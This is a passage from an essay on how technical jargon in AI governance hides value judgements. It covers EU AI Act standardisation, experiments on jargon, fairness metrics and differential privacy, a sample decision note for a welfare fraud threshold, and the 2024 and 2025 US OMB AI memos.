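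The work is far behind schedule. The Commission had asked for all the standards by the end of August 2025. That October, the two standards bodies decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

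The first standard to reach the Official Journal covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work. It took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standards most relevant to the terms "acceptable" and "appropriate" will take longer. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page forecasts that the risk standard will be published on March 30, 2027. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists August 4, 2026 as the start of the project for a separate accuracy standard.

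It is hard to find out who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. "Independents" could include consultants with clients in the industry. Headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay several people to work on a draft full-time, while a charity may have only one person, who also has other duties.

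### Whether standards bodies should settle questions of rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), when the Act was still a proposal. They argued that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making, and that the European Parliament could not veto the results.

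Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint also cited case law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest requires their disclosure. The group concluded that the minutes and the experts' affiliations should be public too. The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. That may be right in law, but it means people get a firm right to read a standard only after the experts have settled its content. They can comment on drafts before then, but this can be expensive. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page lists the risk draft, which was open for comment in Germany until November 11, from €173.40.

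The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the outcome of the inquiry, dated November 25. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested how the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open.

Defenders of delegation can point out that it was deliberate. Since 1985, European legislators have often put "essential requirements" in the law and left the details to standards. They also kept some control. The Parliament and national governments can formally object to a published standard, although the Commission then decides whether to withdraw it. Legislators also foresaw the critics' worry, because Article 41 of the 2024 Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards "insufficiently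 address fundamental rights concerns".

Broad words are also easier to adapt than numbers. "Acceptable" can apply to both an exam-marking system and a safety component in a power station, and its meaning can become stricter as methods improve. The 10^25 training-compute threshold was clear from the start, but it needs revision whenever training becomes more efficient.

People with expertise in rights can also take part. In its request, the Commission tells the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, takes an active part in the committee's work, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the committee's working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC contributed to the quality-management standard from the beginning. The EU helps fund this participation, giving ANEC an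 average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. But that money has to cover work on standards of every kind, and the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The defence is convincing about delegation in general, but less so about "acceptable risk". Legislators left the experts on JTC 21 to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, and the experts' current draft leaves that decision to each provider. The critics' concern about unelected experts therefore applies even more strongly to providers, which have a commercial interest in the answer. It might be reasonable to let a provider propose the acceptable level, since it knows its product best, but it is hard to see why that level should stand unless a regulator happens to challenge it.

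We can't tell from the texts whether legislators understood this. A member of the European Parliament could have voted for Article 9 expecting the standards to set limits, knowing that providers would set their own, or following the party's recommendation without reading the article. The Act is also a compromise among many negotiators, so a clause that one of them drafted carefully may have meant little to the rest. Amendments and records of debates could show what some legislators intended, and interviews might show whether the others knew that "acceptable" could end up as a percentage in a company's risk file.

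## Controlled experiments on jargon, understanding and judgement

Researchers can change the wording of a document, keep everything else the same, and see whether readers respond differently. This could separate the effect of jargon from the effects of secrecy, haste and deference, which usually accompany it in real institutions. But most participants in the experiments below were members of the public, and researchers mostly asked them how hard a text was or what they thought of its subject.

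### Harder to read, but not easier to accept

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues had 650 Americans read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some read versions with ten specialised terms in each paragraph, and others read versions with simpler words. About half the participants could also hold the mouse over underlined terms to see definitions.

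On a seven-point scale for how easy the text was to read, people gave an average rating of 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Jargon accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Definitions made no detectable difference, though some readers may never have opened them. The measure is also slightly circular, because one of the statements people rated was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me."

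The effect on opinions was much smaller. Bullock and colleagues propose a chain in which jargon makes a text harder to read, the difficulty makes people resist its message, and people who resist see more risk in the technology and support it less. Along this chain, removing the jargon raised support by 0.08 points out of seven and lowered perceived risk by 0.11. Bullock and colleagues call the effects large, but they are describing how well the whole model predicted people's answers, including their resistance to the message. Support differed by 0.22 points between people who had definitions and people who didn't, even though definitions hadn't made the text feel easier. The study didn't measure comprehension.

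*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) examined how jargon affected readers' view of themselves. People who read jargon were less interested in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it, even when they were given definitions. The paper has the same four authors and number of participants as Bullock's, and their topics overlap, so both probably describe the same experiment.

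A board member who feels unqualified to discuss a threshold might well leave it to the engineers. The University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds* (2025) reports on a later study of jargon at work by Bullock and Tiffany Bisbey. Older employees found jargon harder to process, but younger ones were less likely to say they would ask for clarification or share information when it confused them. These were only intentions, but they are relevant to the inquiries in which somebody in charge failed to ask.

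Some researchers worry that text without jargon is so easy to read that people overestimate how much they have understood. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested this with 1,192 people and did not reproduce the effect.

### How jargon can make a poor explanation satisfying

Bullock's readers became slightly more resistant, which is awkward for critics of jargon, who expect policymakers to approve technical items without question. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) offers a possible explanation, based on nine experiments with 6,698 people.

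One question in the experiments was why some sweets give off light when crushed. A circular answer was only that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. Another version added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves", which gave a layperson no more information about the cause. Across three such topics, adding jargon to a circular answer raised the average satisfaction rating from 2.81 to about 3.5, though people didn't find the answer any easier to understand. When an answer already explained every step, adding jargon made it no more satisfying, and replacing ordinary words with jargon made it less satisfying.

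Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular answer when it is in plain words, but assume that unfamiliar words fill it. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people can't have been learning anything from them. The effect shrank when people had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly.

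A board paper could easily contain this kind of explanation. A reader who sees "we chose this setting because it is the best one" will probably ask what it is best for. The sentence "we chose this threshold because it is the optimal operating point" gives no more of a reason, but it sounds as if it does.

This is the best experimental support for the argument against jargon, but the experiments were about science, where trusting experts is usually sensible because someone knows the answer, such as why the sweets glow. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about how many honest people a department should investigate, and officials might trust experts less if they realised that this was the question.

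### What difference a name makes

Boeing employees thought that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested more generally how a system's name affects people's view of it. In the first study, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms with no further description. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18% in how capable it seemed and 11% in how complex. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "automated system" and less controllable than "computer program".

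Some of these differences are unsurprising, because people think of different things when they read "robot" and "statistical model". But the term made no significant difference to whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting reoffending and evaluating job applications.

The second study gave 622 people a scenario in which a system either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or rated customer-service staff from recordings of their calls. Within each version, only the system's name changed, except that some people read about a human manager instead. Overall, people thought an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" was fairer than "artificial intelligence", and trusted it more. But the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of the six names for evaluating staff and the least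 favourable for assigning jobs.

An agency could therefore win some trust by choosing a name carefully, without changing the software. But the name had no effect on people's combined answers to seven questions about whether the procedure was just, including one about whether it was free of bias. Langer and colleagues suggest that effects on individual questions may have cancelled out. Another possible explanation is that a name changes people's general impression of a system more than their judgement of how it treats someone.

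### Fairness rules without the jargon

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) explained statistical definitions of fairness in everyday words, as rules a hiring manager has to follow. The study didn't compare these explanations with technical ones, so it shows how much difficulty remains once most of the jargon is removed.

In the first of two surveys, 147 people read about demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates, and then answered nine questions about it. One was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which it doesn't. The average score was 6.2 overall, 7.0 among people who disagreed with the rule and 5.5 among those who agreed with it.

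The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four rules, this time with pictures. The average score was 53%, not much better than guessing, since most questions had only two possible answers. People's confidence in their understanding was unrelated to their score. Those with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who hadn't finished high school.

The hardest rule, about false negatives, required an employer to turn down the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. Several participants said they didn't understand why an employer would turn down qualified people. Plain words were not enough, because the rule makes sense only to someone who already accepts that any selection process makes mistakes.

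People who understood their rule better were again more likely to dislike it, but the correlation was weak (0.11, or about 1% of the variation). The researchers couldn't assign understanding at random, so something else, such as education, may explain the link. They also had to drop several questions that didn't fit with the rest, which left only four for the false-negative rule.

Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may dislike it because they see what it sacrifices. They also raise the more worrying possibility that the people who understand a system least will be the least likely to protest. Of the things these experiments measure, dislike comes closest to showing whether people recognise a value judgement, but it is a weak proxy, because someone can dislike a rule without noticing the trade-off, or notice the trade-off and approve of it.

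### Explaining differential privacy

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic work, and used them to prepare six typical ones. They then asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. Most read one of the six descriptions, and the rest read none.

One fairly plain description said that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". People who read it had 2.58 times the odds of thinking a hacker could not learn their information, compared with people who saw no description. For instance, if 30% would have thought this without a description, reading it would raise the figure to about 53%.

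In a system like the census, a hacker who broke in could still read everyone's exact answers, because the organisation keeps them and adds noise only to what it publishes. The description that led people to believe otherwise also gave them false confidence about court orders, the organisation's own analysts and sharing with other organisations. A dense mathematical description gave people false confidence only about the analysts and sharing with other organisations.

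None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share their data. An earlier set of experiments, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), found that such descriptions did increase willingness to share. But it used longer descriptions and excluded people who still misunderstood after a second reading, which a public agency can't do.

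The six descriptions also left out epsilon, the privacy parameter in the census dispute. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tried to explain it to 963 people. Participants imagined a staff survey that asked whether their manager supported them adequately. They wanted to answer "no" but feared the manager would find out and retaliate. The manager would see only the number of "no" answers, with noise added.

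The study assumes the worst case, in which the manager knows that everyone else will answer "yes". The true count is then one if the employee takes part and zero if they don't. The manager's best guess is that the employee said "no" whenever the published number is above 0.5. With the type of noise in the study, the chance of this happening when the employee did *not* take part is

½ × exp(−*ε*/2)

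If the employee does take part, the chance is 1 minus this figure. For the four settings in the study, the results are:

| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that suggest a "no" if the employee stays out | Reports out of 100 that suggest a "no" if the employee takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

The format that worked gave people two numbers for a single epsilon setting. At an epsilon of 0.5, people read that 39 out of 100 possible reports would make the manager believe they had answered "no" if they stayed out, compared with 61 out of 100 if they took part. Another version added a grid of 100 icons for each choice.

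The format that failed showed five possible reports for each choice and left people to compare them. In an invented example, a reader might see −1.8, 0.3, 0.9, 2.6 and 4.1 for taking part, and −3.0, −0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 2.2 for staying out. Working out odds from ten numbers is hard, especially when some are negative counts of people, even though concrete examples often help people understand.

Participants then marked two statements true or false. One was that the manager was more likely to suspect them if they took part, and the other was that the manager was more than twice as likely to. Compared with people who saw the sample reports, people who read the two numbers had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who also saw the icons had 7.6 times the odds. People who saw the sample reports also did worse than a group whose survey had no privacy protection, though the questions were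 simpler for that group.

Yet the people who saw sample reports were the most willing to take part. Their odds of taking part were nearly four times those of people who read a general description without epsilon, while the odds for the other two formats were about twice as high. As in Saha's surveys, the people with the weakest understanding were the least likely to object. They may have taken the strange numbers as a sign of strong protection.

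People were less willing to take part when epsilon was higher, and *To share or not to share* (2023) also found that refusals rose with epsilon. This is good evidence that laypeople can use a technical setting sensibly once somebody has worked out what it means for them.

The effect on one person is much harder to calculate for the census than in this experiment, because the census has so many tables. The participants were also deciding only about their own data, while a committee that sets epsilon for a whole country has to weigh privacy against accuracy. The explanations covered only privacy. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest adding information about accuracy, since some participants wanted their answer to count.

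### Are the sentences the real problem?

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) argue in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* that contracts are hard to read mainly because of how lawyers write, not because legal ideas are difficult. In a collection of about 10 million words, they found that rare words, passive verbs and "centre-embedded" clauses are far more common in contracts than in other kinds of text. A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause, so the reader has to remember the first part of the sentence until the rest arrives.

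In two experiments with 184 people in total, participants understood and remembered less of the passages that contained features such as centre-embedding and unnecessary jargon. Centre-embedding had the largest effect, according to MIT, where the research took place. MIT News reports that lawyers in a later study also preferred plain English.

A specialist in contract drafting is unconvinced by the emphasis on centre-embedding. *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, from Adams on Contract Drafting, discusses a later paper by the same group and complains that the term in effect means fairly long sentences. If so, the practical advice is much the same.

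Interrupted clauses can also make technical documents hard to follow, as in this sentence: "The threshold that the supplier, after the pilot that the department ran in May, recommended will apply to all claims." It has only one technical term, and replacing "threshold" with "cut-off score" would hardly help. A clearer version is: "The department ran a pilot in May. The supplier then recommended a threshold, which will apply to all claims." Defining terms in the middle of a sentence can make the problem worse, because each definition adds another interruption.

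However, sentence structure doesn't explain the problem in the fraud example. "Setting A raises recall from 50% to 80%" is a short, simple sentence, but a board could still miss what it means for honest claimants. A contract can replace "lessor" with "landlord" without losing meaning, but "recall" has no everyday synonym, so a writer who replaces it has to say what the system finds and what it misses.

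Grammar can also hide a decision in a sentence that is easy to read. The AI Act's passive phrase "is judged to be acceptable" leaves out who does the judging, and a reader could score full marks on a comprehension test about it without wondering who that is.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured whether people recognised that a technical choice was also a value judgement. None studied legislators or officials as a separate group, and none tested plain-language explanations written by AI, which an official can now get in seconds.

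An experiment could give officials a realistic meeting agenda with, say, eight items, and ask which ones they would approve without discussion. One item would be the choice between the two settings for the fraud detector. Another would be a purely technical matter in equally heavy jargon, such as how to index a database. The researchers shouldn't mention values or ethics beforehand, because that would tell the officials what to look for.

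Each official would see one of these descriptions of the change from Setting B to Setting A:

| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| Technical | Recall rises from 50% to 80%, and precision falls from 62.5% to 40%. |
| Counts | For every 100 frauds, the system catches 80 instead of 50 and flags 120 honest people instead of 30. |
| Vague | The system will be better at finding fraud. |

The technical version and the counts contain the same information. The vague version contains less but resembles a lot of administrative prose. If officials picked out the fraud item more often in the technical version than in the vague one, this would support the view that precise terms can expose a choice.

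The database item guards against mistaking general suspicion for success. If jargon makes officials suspicious of everything, as Bullock's results might suggest, they will want to discuss the database too. The useful measure is therefore how much more often they pick out the fraud item than the database item.

The researchers could then ask the officials whether they or the engineers should decide each item, and why. Raters who don't know which version an official saw would judge whether the answers mention a trade-off between catching fraud and troubling honest people. Finally, they would ask the officials how many more honest people the new setting affects. If some officials answer correctly but still leave the decision to the engineers, that would suggest the problem is how they see their role, as Nouws argues about Dutch public servants, and not vocabulary.

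Further versions could test the other explanations. One pair would present the same facts in short sentences and in tangled ones, to measure how much of the effect comes from sentence structure. Another pair would add an empty reason, worded technically in one version ("because this is the optimal operating point") and plainly in the other ("because this is the best setting"). If Cruz and Lombrozo's explanation applies to officials, they should be less likely to ask for a discussion after reading the technical reason than after reading the plain one.

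Finding enough officials would be the main difficulty. Suppose 40% of those who read the technical version pick out the fraud item, compared with 55% of those who read the counts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 170 people in each group. If only 50% of those who read the counts picked it out, researchers would need about 385 in each group, or 770 in total, which is more than the number of MPs in the House of Commons. Local councillors and agency managers would be easier to recruit.

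Officials also often decide in groups, and one person who notices the choice can raise it for everyone. If each of seven committee members independently had a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be 52%. Wording that doubled each member's chance to 20% would raise the committee's to 79%. But the members' chances aren't independent, because they all read the same paper and may defer to the same adviser, so the experiment would eventually have to test whole committees.

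## Remedies and the evidence for them

Proposals to help officials notice value judgements would change how people describe a system, how it works, who discusses it, or how an agency approves it. Governments have tried versions of most of these proposals. The evidence mainly covers activity, such as how many records a government published or specialists it hired. It rarely shows whether officials recognised more value judgements as a result.

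### Changing the description

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires US federal agencies to write clearly when they tell people how to get a benefit, pay their taxes or comply with a rule. It doesn't cover regulations, and nobody can enforce it in court. It also applies only to documents for the public, so it excludes a paper in which engineers ask a department's leaders to approve a threshold.

A government could easily extend the plain-language duty to internal papers. Experiments suggest that this would make the papers easier for officials to read, but not that it would help them spot the value judgements. Plain words can also mislead, as when Allegheny County described a prediction of foster care as a prediction of "harm". A writer could also obey a plain-language rule with the sentence "The system will be better at finding fraud", which is clear but doesn't mention how the system will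 affect honest people. It would be more useful to require writers to state what each setting does to people.

Public registers address an earlier problem, that officials and the public may not know a system exists. In Britain, public bodies publish transparency records for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about people or interact with them directly. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part. In February 2024 the government said these records would become compulsory for its departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee later reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025.

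A full register can be hard to use. American federal agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in their 2024 inventory, according to Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than eight working weeks. One agency uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs and another to estimate veterans' risk of suicide, and a member of Congress who cares about the veterans has to find that entry among many unrelated ones. Once found, an entry can expose a value judgement only if it gives the setting and its effects.

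Judson and Feigenbaum propose a new kind of survey, the "Systematization of Knowledge for Practitioners". Computer scientists already write surveys for each other that organise the research on a technique. The new surveys would explain a technique's models, assumptions and parameters to the lawyers, regulators and policymakers who have to govern its use.

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published draft guidelines and interactive software to help people "of all backgrounds" judge the promises that come with differential privacy. Such guidance can explain only the general effect of epsilon, the setting that controls how strong the privacy protection is. Somebody still has to work out how a particular epsilon would affect a particular town's figures.

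In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed "ethical disclosure by default" for standards under the EU's AI Act. The standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the hard ethical choices to people with the legitimacy to make them locally. For example, the maker of a hiring filter might have to publish how many qualified applicants the filter rejects at each of several thresholds. An employer could then choose a threshold after talking to its staff.

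This would give providers less freedom than the current draft of the risk standard, which lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But a small employer may not know how to choose, and applicants still wouldn't have a say.

### A decision note on one page

An official who has to approve a setting needs a much shorter document than a register or a survey. The note below is for the invented welfare department with 10,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent. It assumes that an investigation costs £300 and stops the claimant's payments for three weeks, and that each missed fraud costs the department £2,000.

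*Decision needed: how sure should the department be before it investigates a claim?*

| For every 10,000 claims | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Random checks, no software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Frauds caught | 400 | 250 | 20 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 250 | 480 |
| Honest people who lose three weeks' payments | 600 | 150 | 380 |
| Cost of investigations and missed frauds | £500,000 | £620,000 | £1,080,000 |

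- *Who bears the errors:* Honest claimants bear the cost of wrongful investigations, and taxpayers bear the cost of missed frauds. In last year's test, people whose first language is not English were 10% of claimants but 20% of the honest people investigated, at both thresholds.
- *Who decides:* The minister, who signs the note and gives a reason. Engineers may not move the threshold without a new note.
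- *Review:* After six months, or sooner if honest people make up more than 65% of those investigated or the supplier changes the model.
- *Technical record:* Recall is 80%, 50% and 4% for the three options, and precision is 40%, 62.5% and 5%.

The lower threshold saves the department £120,000 compared with the higher one, but leaves 450 more honest people without payments for three weeks. The department saves about £267 for each additional person affected. A minister could reasonably choose either threshold, but would find it hard to claim afterwards that the choice was purely technical.

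The last line of the note keeps the exact terms so that an auditor can check the plain wording against them. The note includes random checks because readers need a comparison to judge the figure of 150 wrongful investigations. The same number of checks made without software would produce 380.

The note's writer still has a lot of influence. The bottom row of the table counts only the department's money, so a minister who read only that row would pick the lower threshold without considering three weeks of missed rent. Another writer might have put a price on that hardship, which would also be a value judgement.

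Review dates matter because software changes after it is approved. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* describes a similar idea for safety certification, in which a plan made in advance helps determine which later changes require a new certificate. The decision note is untested, and the closest evidence is the experiment on explaining epsilon with two stated numbers.

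### Changing the system

A note describes a setting once, while the software may run for years. In their 2019 article on procurement, Mulligan and Bamberger propose "contestable design", which shows users the value-laden settings of a system and keeps people involved as it changes. They set three requirements, which the fraud detector can illustrate:

1. *Design should expose built-in values.* The software would display the threshold on the screen, with the number of honest people investigated so far, instead of keeping it in a settings file.
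2. *Design should trigger human engagement.* The software would not run until somebody had chosen a threshold, and it would alert a manager if the share of honest people among those investigated rose.
3. *Design should promote contestation about social and political values.* Staff and claimants' groups could try other thresholds on past cases, and send their objections to someone with the authority to change the setting.

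The second requirement could change how police use software like Amazon's face-recognition tool, which set the threshold to 80% by default. If the field had been blank, an officer would at least have had to ask what threshold to enter.

The website that lets kidney committee members explore thousands of possible policies comes fairly close to meeting the third requirement. But it is for people who already know they are making policy, so it can't show whether such a tool would alert people who don't.

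Live controls can also cause unfairness. If every local office could set its own threshold, people with identical claims would be treated differently depending on where they lived. It would be safer to let staff test other settings but require an official decision to change the one in use. Busy staff may also click through an alert without reading it.

More fundamentally, designers can expose only the settings they recognise as important. Even a screen showing every weight in Allegheny's model would have left out the rule for combining a household's scores.

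### Changing who is in the room

Many agencies have no one who can tell which settings matter. In 2019 Mulligan and Bamberger suggested building on two central teams of government technologists, the US Digital Service and 18F. President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service in January 2025, and the General Services Administration closed 18F that March. A central team costs less than putting experts in every agency but is easier to abolish.

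The Biden administration also tried direct hiring. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, describe a "talent surge" that followed an executive order of October 2023. Mulligan was a senior White House technology official in 2023 and 2024, so this is partly a participant's account. The administration had made over 200 hires through its technology programmes by the end of July 2024. The Department of Homeland Security hired nearly 50 people for work such as immigration services and countering fentanyl networks. A planned reserve of outside experts whom agencies could borrow for short projects was not running when the administration ended.

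The hiring guidance may have been as important as the numbers. It listed "values-driven design" among the technical skills that agencies should look for, including making sure that users learn about important value-related design choices. An engineer hired under that description could not easily say that explaining the threshold was somebody else's job. The guidance partly addresses a problem Nouws found, which is that public servants underestimate their influence when they don't see themselves as designers. His four design principles include creating a post for someone who designs the software, the rules and the staff's work as one system. He tested his proposals in a simulation, which can't show what would happen in a working agency.

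Since 2024, federal agencies have also had to appoint a chief AI officer. At least 57 had done so by July of that year, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept the post but changed its emphasis. MeriTalk quotes an April 2025 fact sheet describing the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They also oversee risk management. An officer whose job is to speed up the use of AI has a reason not to tell an agency head that a threshold needs a long discussion.

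Bringing in new experts can reduce the influence of existing ones. When the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, computer scientists joined the working groups of two committees that oversee the census. Abdu and colleagues note that demographers and political advocates, who had understood the earlier system, could no longer follow the new one with confidence. The bureau gained expertise in privacy mathematics, but some people who knew how communities use the figures lost influence.

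Abdu and colleagues want trusted experts within the affected communities, because one group can't pass on its understanding to another through documents alone. The obvious difficulty is how to pay these experts. If the agency chooses the adviser, the community may not trust the advice, so it would make more sense to give the money to a tribal council and let the council choose. Even a good adviser can't force an agency to agree, as the bureau's refusal over tribal counts showed.

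Public participation has the same weakness. Researchers cited by Abdu and colleagues use "participation-washing" for exercises that make an organisation look open without changing its decisions. The redesign of kidney allocation is the best counterexample in the earlier cases, since patients' objections helped to defeat a proposal. They had seats on the board, a chart of the effects and years to argue, none of which a comment form on a website provides.

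### Changing the procedure

Agencies buy much of their software from companies, under rules meant to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Mulligan and Bamberger contrast this "procurement mindset" with a "policymaking mindset", in which an agency has to give reasons, keep a record and let the public comment.

In January 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services requested bids for a contractor to coordinate AI purchases for a range of agencies. It called this "the next logical step" towards using the technology in all phases of government work. Mulligan and Bamberger object that the request treated machine learning as equipment for a job somebody had already defined.

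No agency could hold a public consultation on every setting. Mulligan and Bamberger would focus public input on design choices that limit the agency's later discretion or favor one value over another. By that test, the fraud threshold would need a public process, but database indexing would not. Some choices are harder to classify, such as the cut-off for selecting variables in Allegheny's model, which looked like routine statistics but affected families' scores. Someone with technical knowledge has to identify such cases before the public can comment on them.

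The federal government has used an open process to study at least one technical question, whether it is too dangerous for AI developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Publishing the weights lets other people adapt the model and remove its safeguards. President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to study the question, and officials asked for written comments and held public meetings.

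Commenters added competition and scientific research to a debate that had been mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2024 the officials recommended closer monitoring and no restrictions for the time being. Mulligan and Bamberger call the process a model for such decisions. But the president had personally assigned this one prominent question, and a welfare department's routine adjustment to a threshold is unlikely to attract as many comments.

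A public process also depends on records, and AI complicates record-keeping. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Whether the material counts as a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relies on the output to make a decision. Agencies may destroy some of these records once they have served their purpose. If a manager asks a chatbot what "recall" means, gets a misleading answer and approves a setting based on it, an investigator might later find the approval but not the chatbot's explanation.

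### Impact assessments

Before using a system, an agency that must do an impact assessment has to write down what the system could do to people. Canada's version is a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Officials answer questions about the system's purpose, the stakes, how easily the agency could reverse a decision, and what the system might do to people's rights. They also answer questions about safeguards, which can lower the score. The score puts the system in a tier, and higher tiers bring stricter requirements for outside review, notice, human oversight and approval. The agency then publishes the assessment.

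This is simple to use and makes agencies ask some of the right questions. But as Friedler and Selbst point out, a department can offset one kind of risk with an unrelated safeguard, because both go into the same total. Officials can explain many of their answers in text boxes, but the explanations don't affect the score, so a careful paragraph about 450 honest people would change it only if it led somebody to change an answer. Friedler and Selbst add that the only firm barrier to using a system is the requirement that certain people approve it.

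An agency can also complete a risk management process without deciding how much risk to accept. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from 2023, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Friedler and Selbst observe that an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could follow the guide while doing little or nothing about the risks.

Mulligan and Bamberger support impact assessments but repeat a warning from the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman that these assessments can turn into box-ticking and make harmful practices look respectable. Participants in the workshop on accountable software reported seeing a similar problem, "symbolic compliance", in which a company's real practices don't match its public claims or audit reports.

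### What remains of the Biden administration's rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, made the fullest attempt to combine these remedies in March 2024, when it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had to assess each use of AI, such as helping to decide on benefits, and not just the software. This was a sensible change because the same model can be harmless in one office and do serious harm in another.

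On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced the 2024 memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The comparison below draws on the new text and on accounts by Friedler and Selbst and by Mulligan and Bamberger. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so she is not a neutral judge of its replacement.

| Measure | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
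|---|---|---|
| Public list of AI uses | Required, with documentation in plain language | Required every year, with no mention of plain language in that provision |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with an internal reviewer and a signature accepting the risk |
| Consulting the public | Agencies consult affected communities | Agencies offer a way to give feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Telling people about a decision that harmed them | Required | Removed |
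| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Removed, except as an option in some pilots |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Discrimination | Agencies address unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Agencies address unlawful discrimination |
| A system that breaks the rules | Agencies stop using it | Agencies stop using it |

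Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much survived. The losses fall mainly on the people affected. Someone whose benefit claim was rejected with the help of an AI system may still be able to appeal, but the agency no longer has to disclose that AI was involved unless another rule requires it. Without that disclosure, the person may not know that a threshold was applied, which makes it hard to contest.

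The 2025 memo is also much shorter, at about 9,700 words, down from 14,700. The cuts made the policy harder to interpret, even though supporters of plain writing usually want shorter documents. The earlier memo told agencies to reduce disparities that lead to discrimination or harmful bias. The later one tells them to "implement appropriate mitigations", so an agency that wants to do very little can call that appropriate. Friedler and Selbst can't always tell whether a cut was editing or a change of policy, though they think this change was probably deliberate.

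The signature helps most with the problem of hidden choices, because a named person has to accept the risk. But the list of required contents doesn't include the threshold, the other settings engineers considered, or the number of people harmed by each type of error. An official could sign a complete assessment of the fraud detector without learning about the 450. The memo also assigns these decisions to "the lowest appropriate level", which may be well below anyone the public can vote out.

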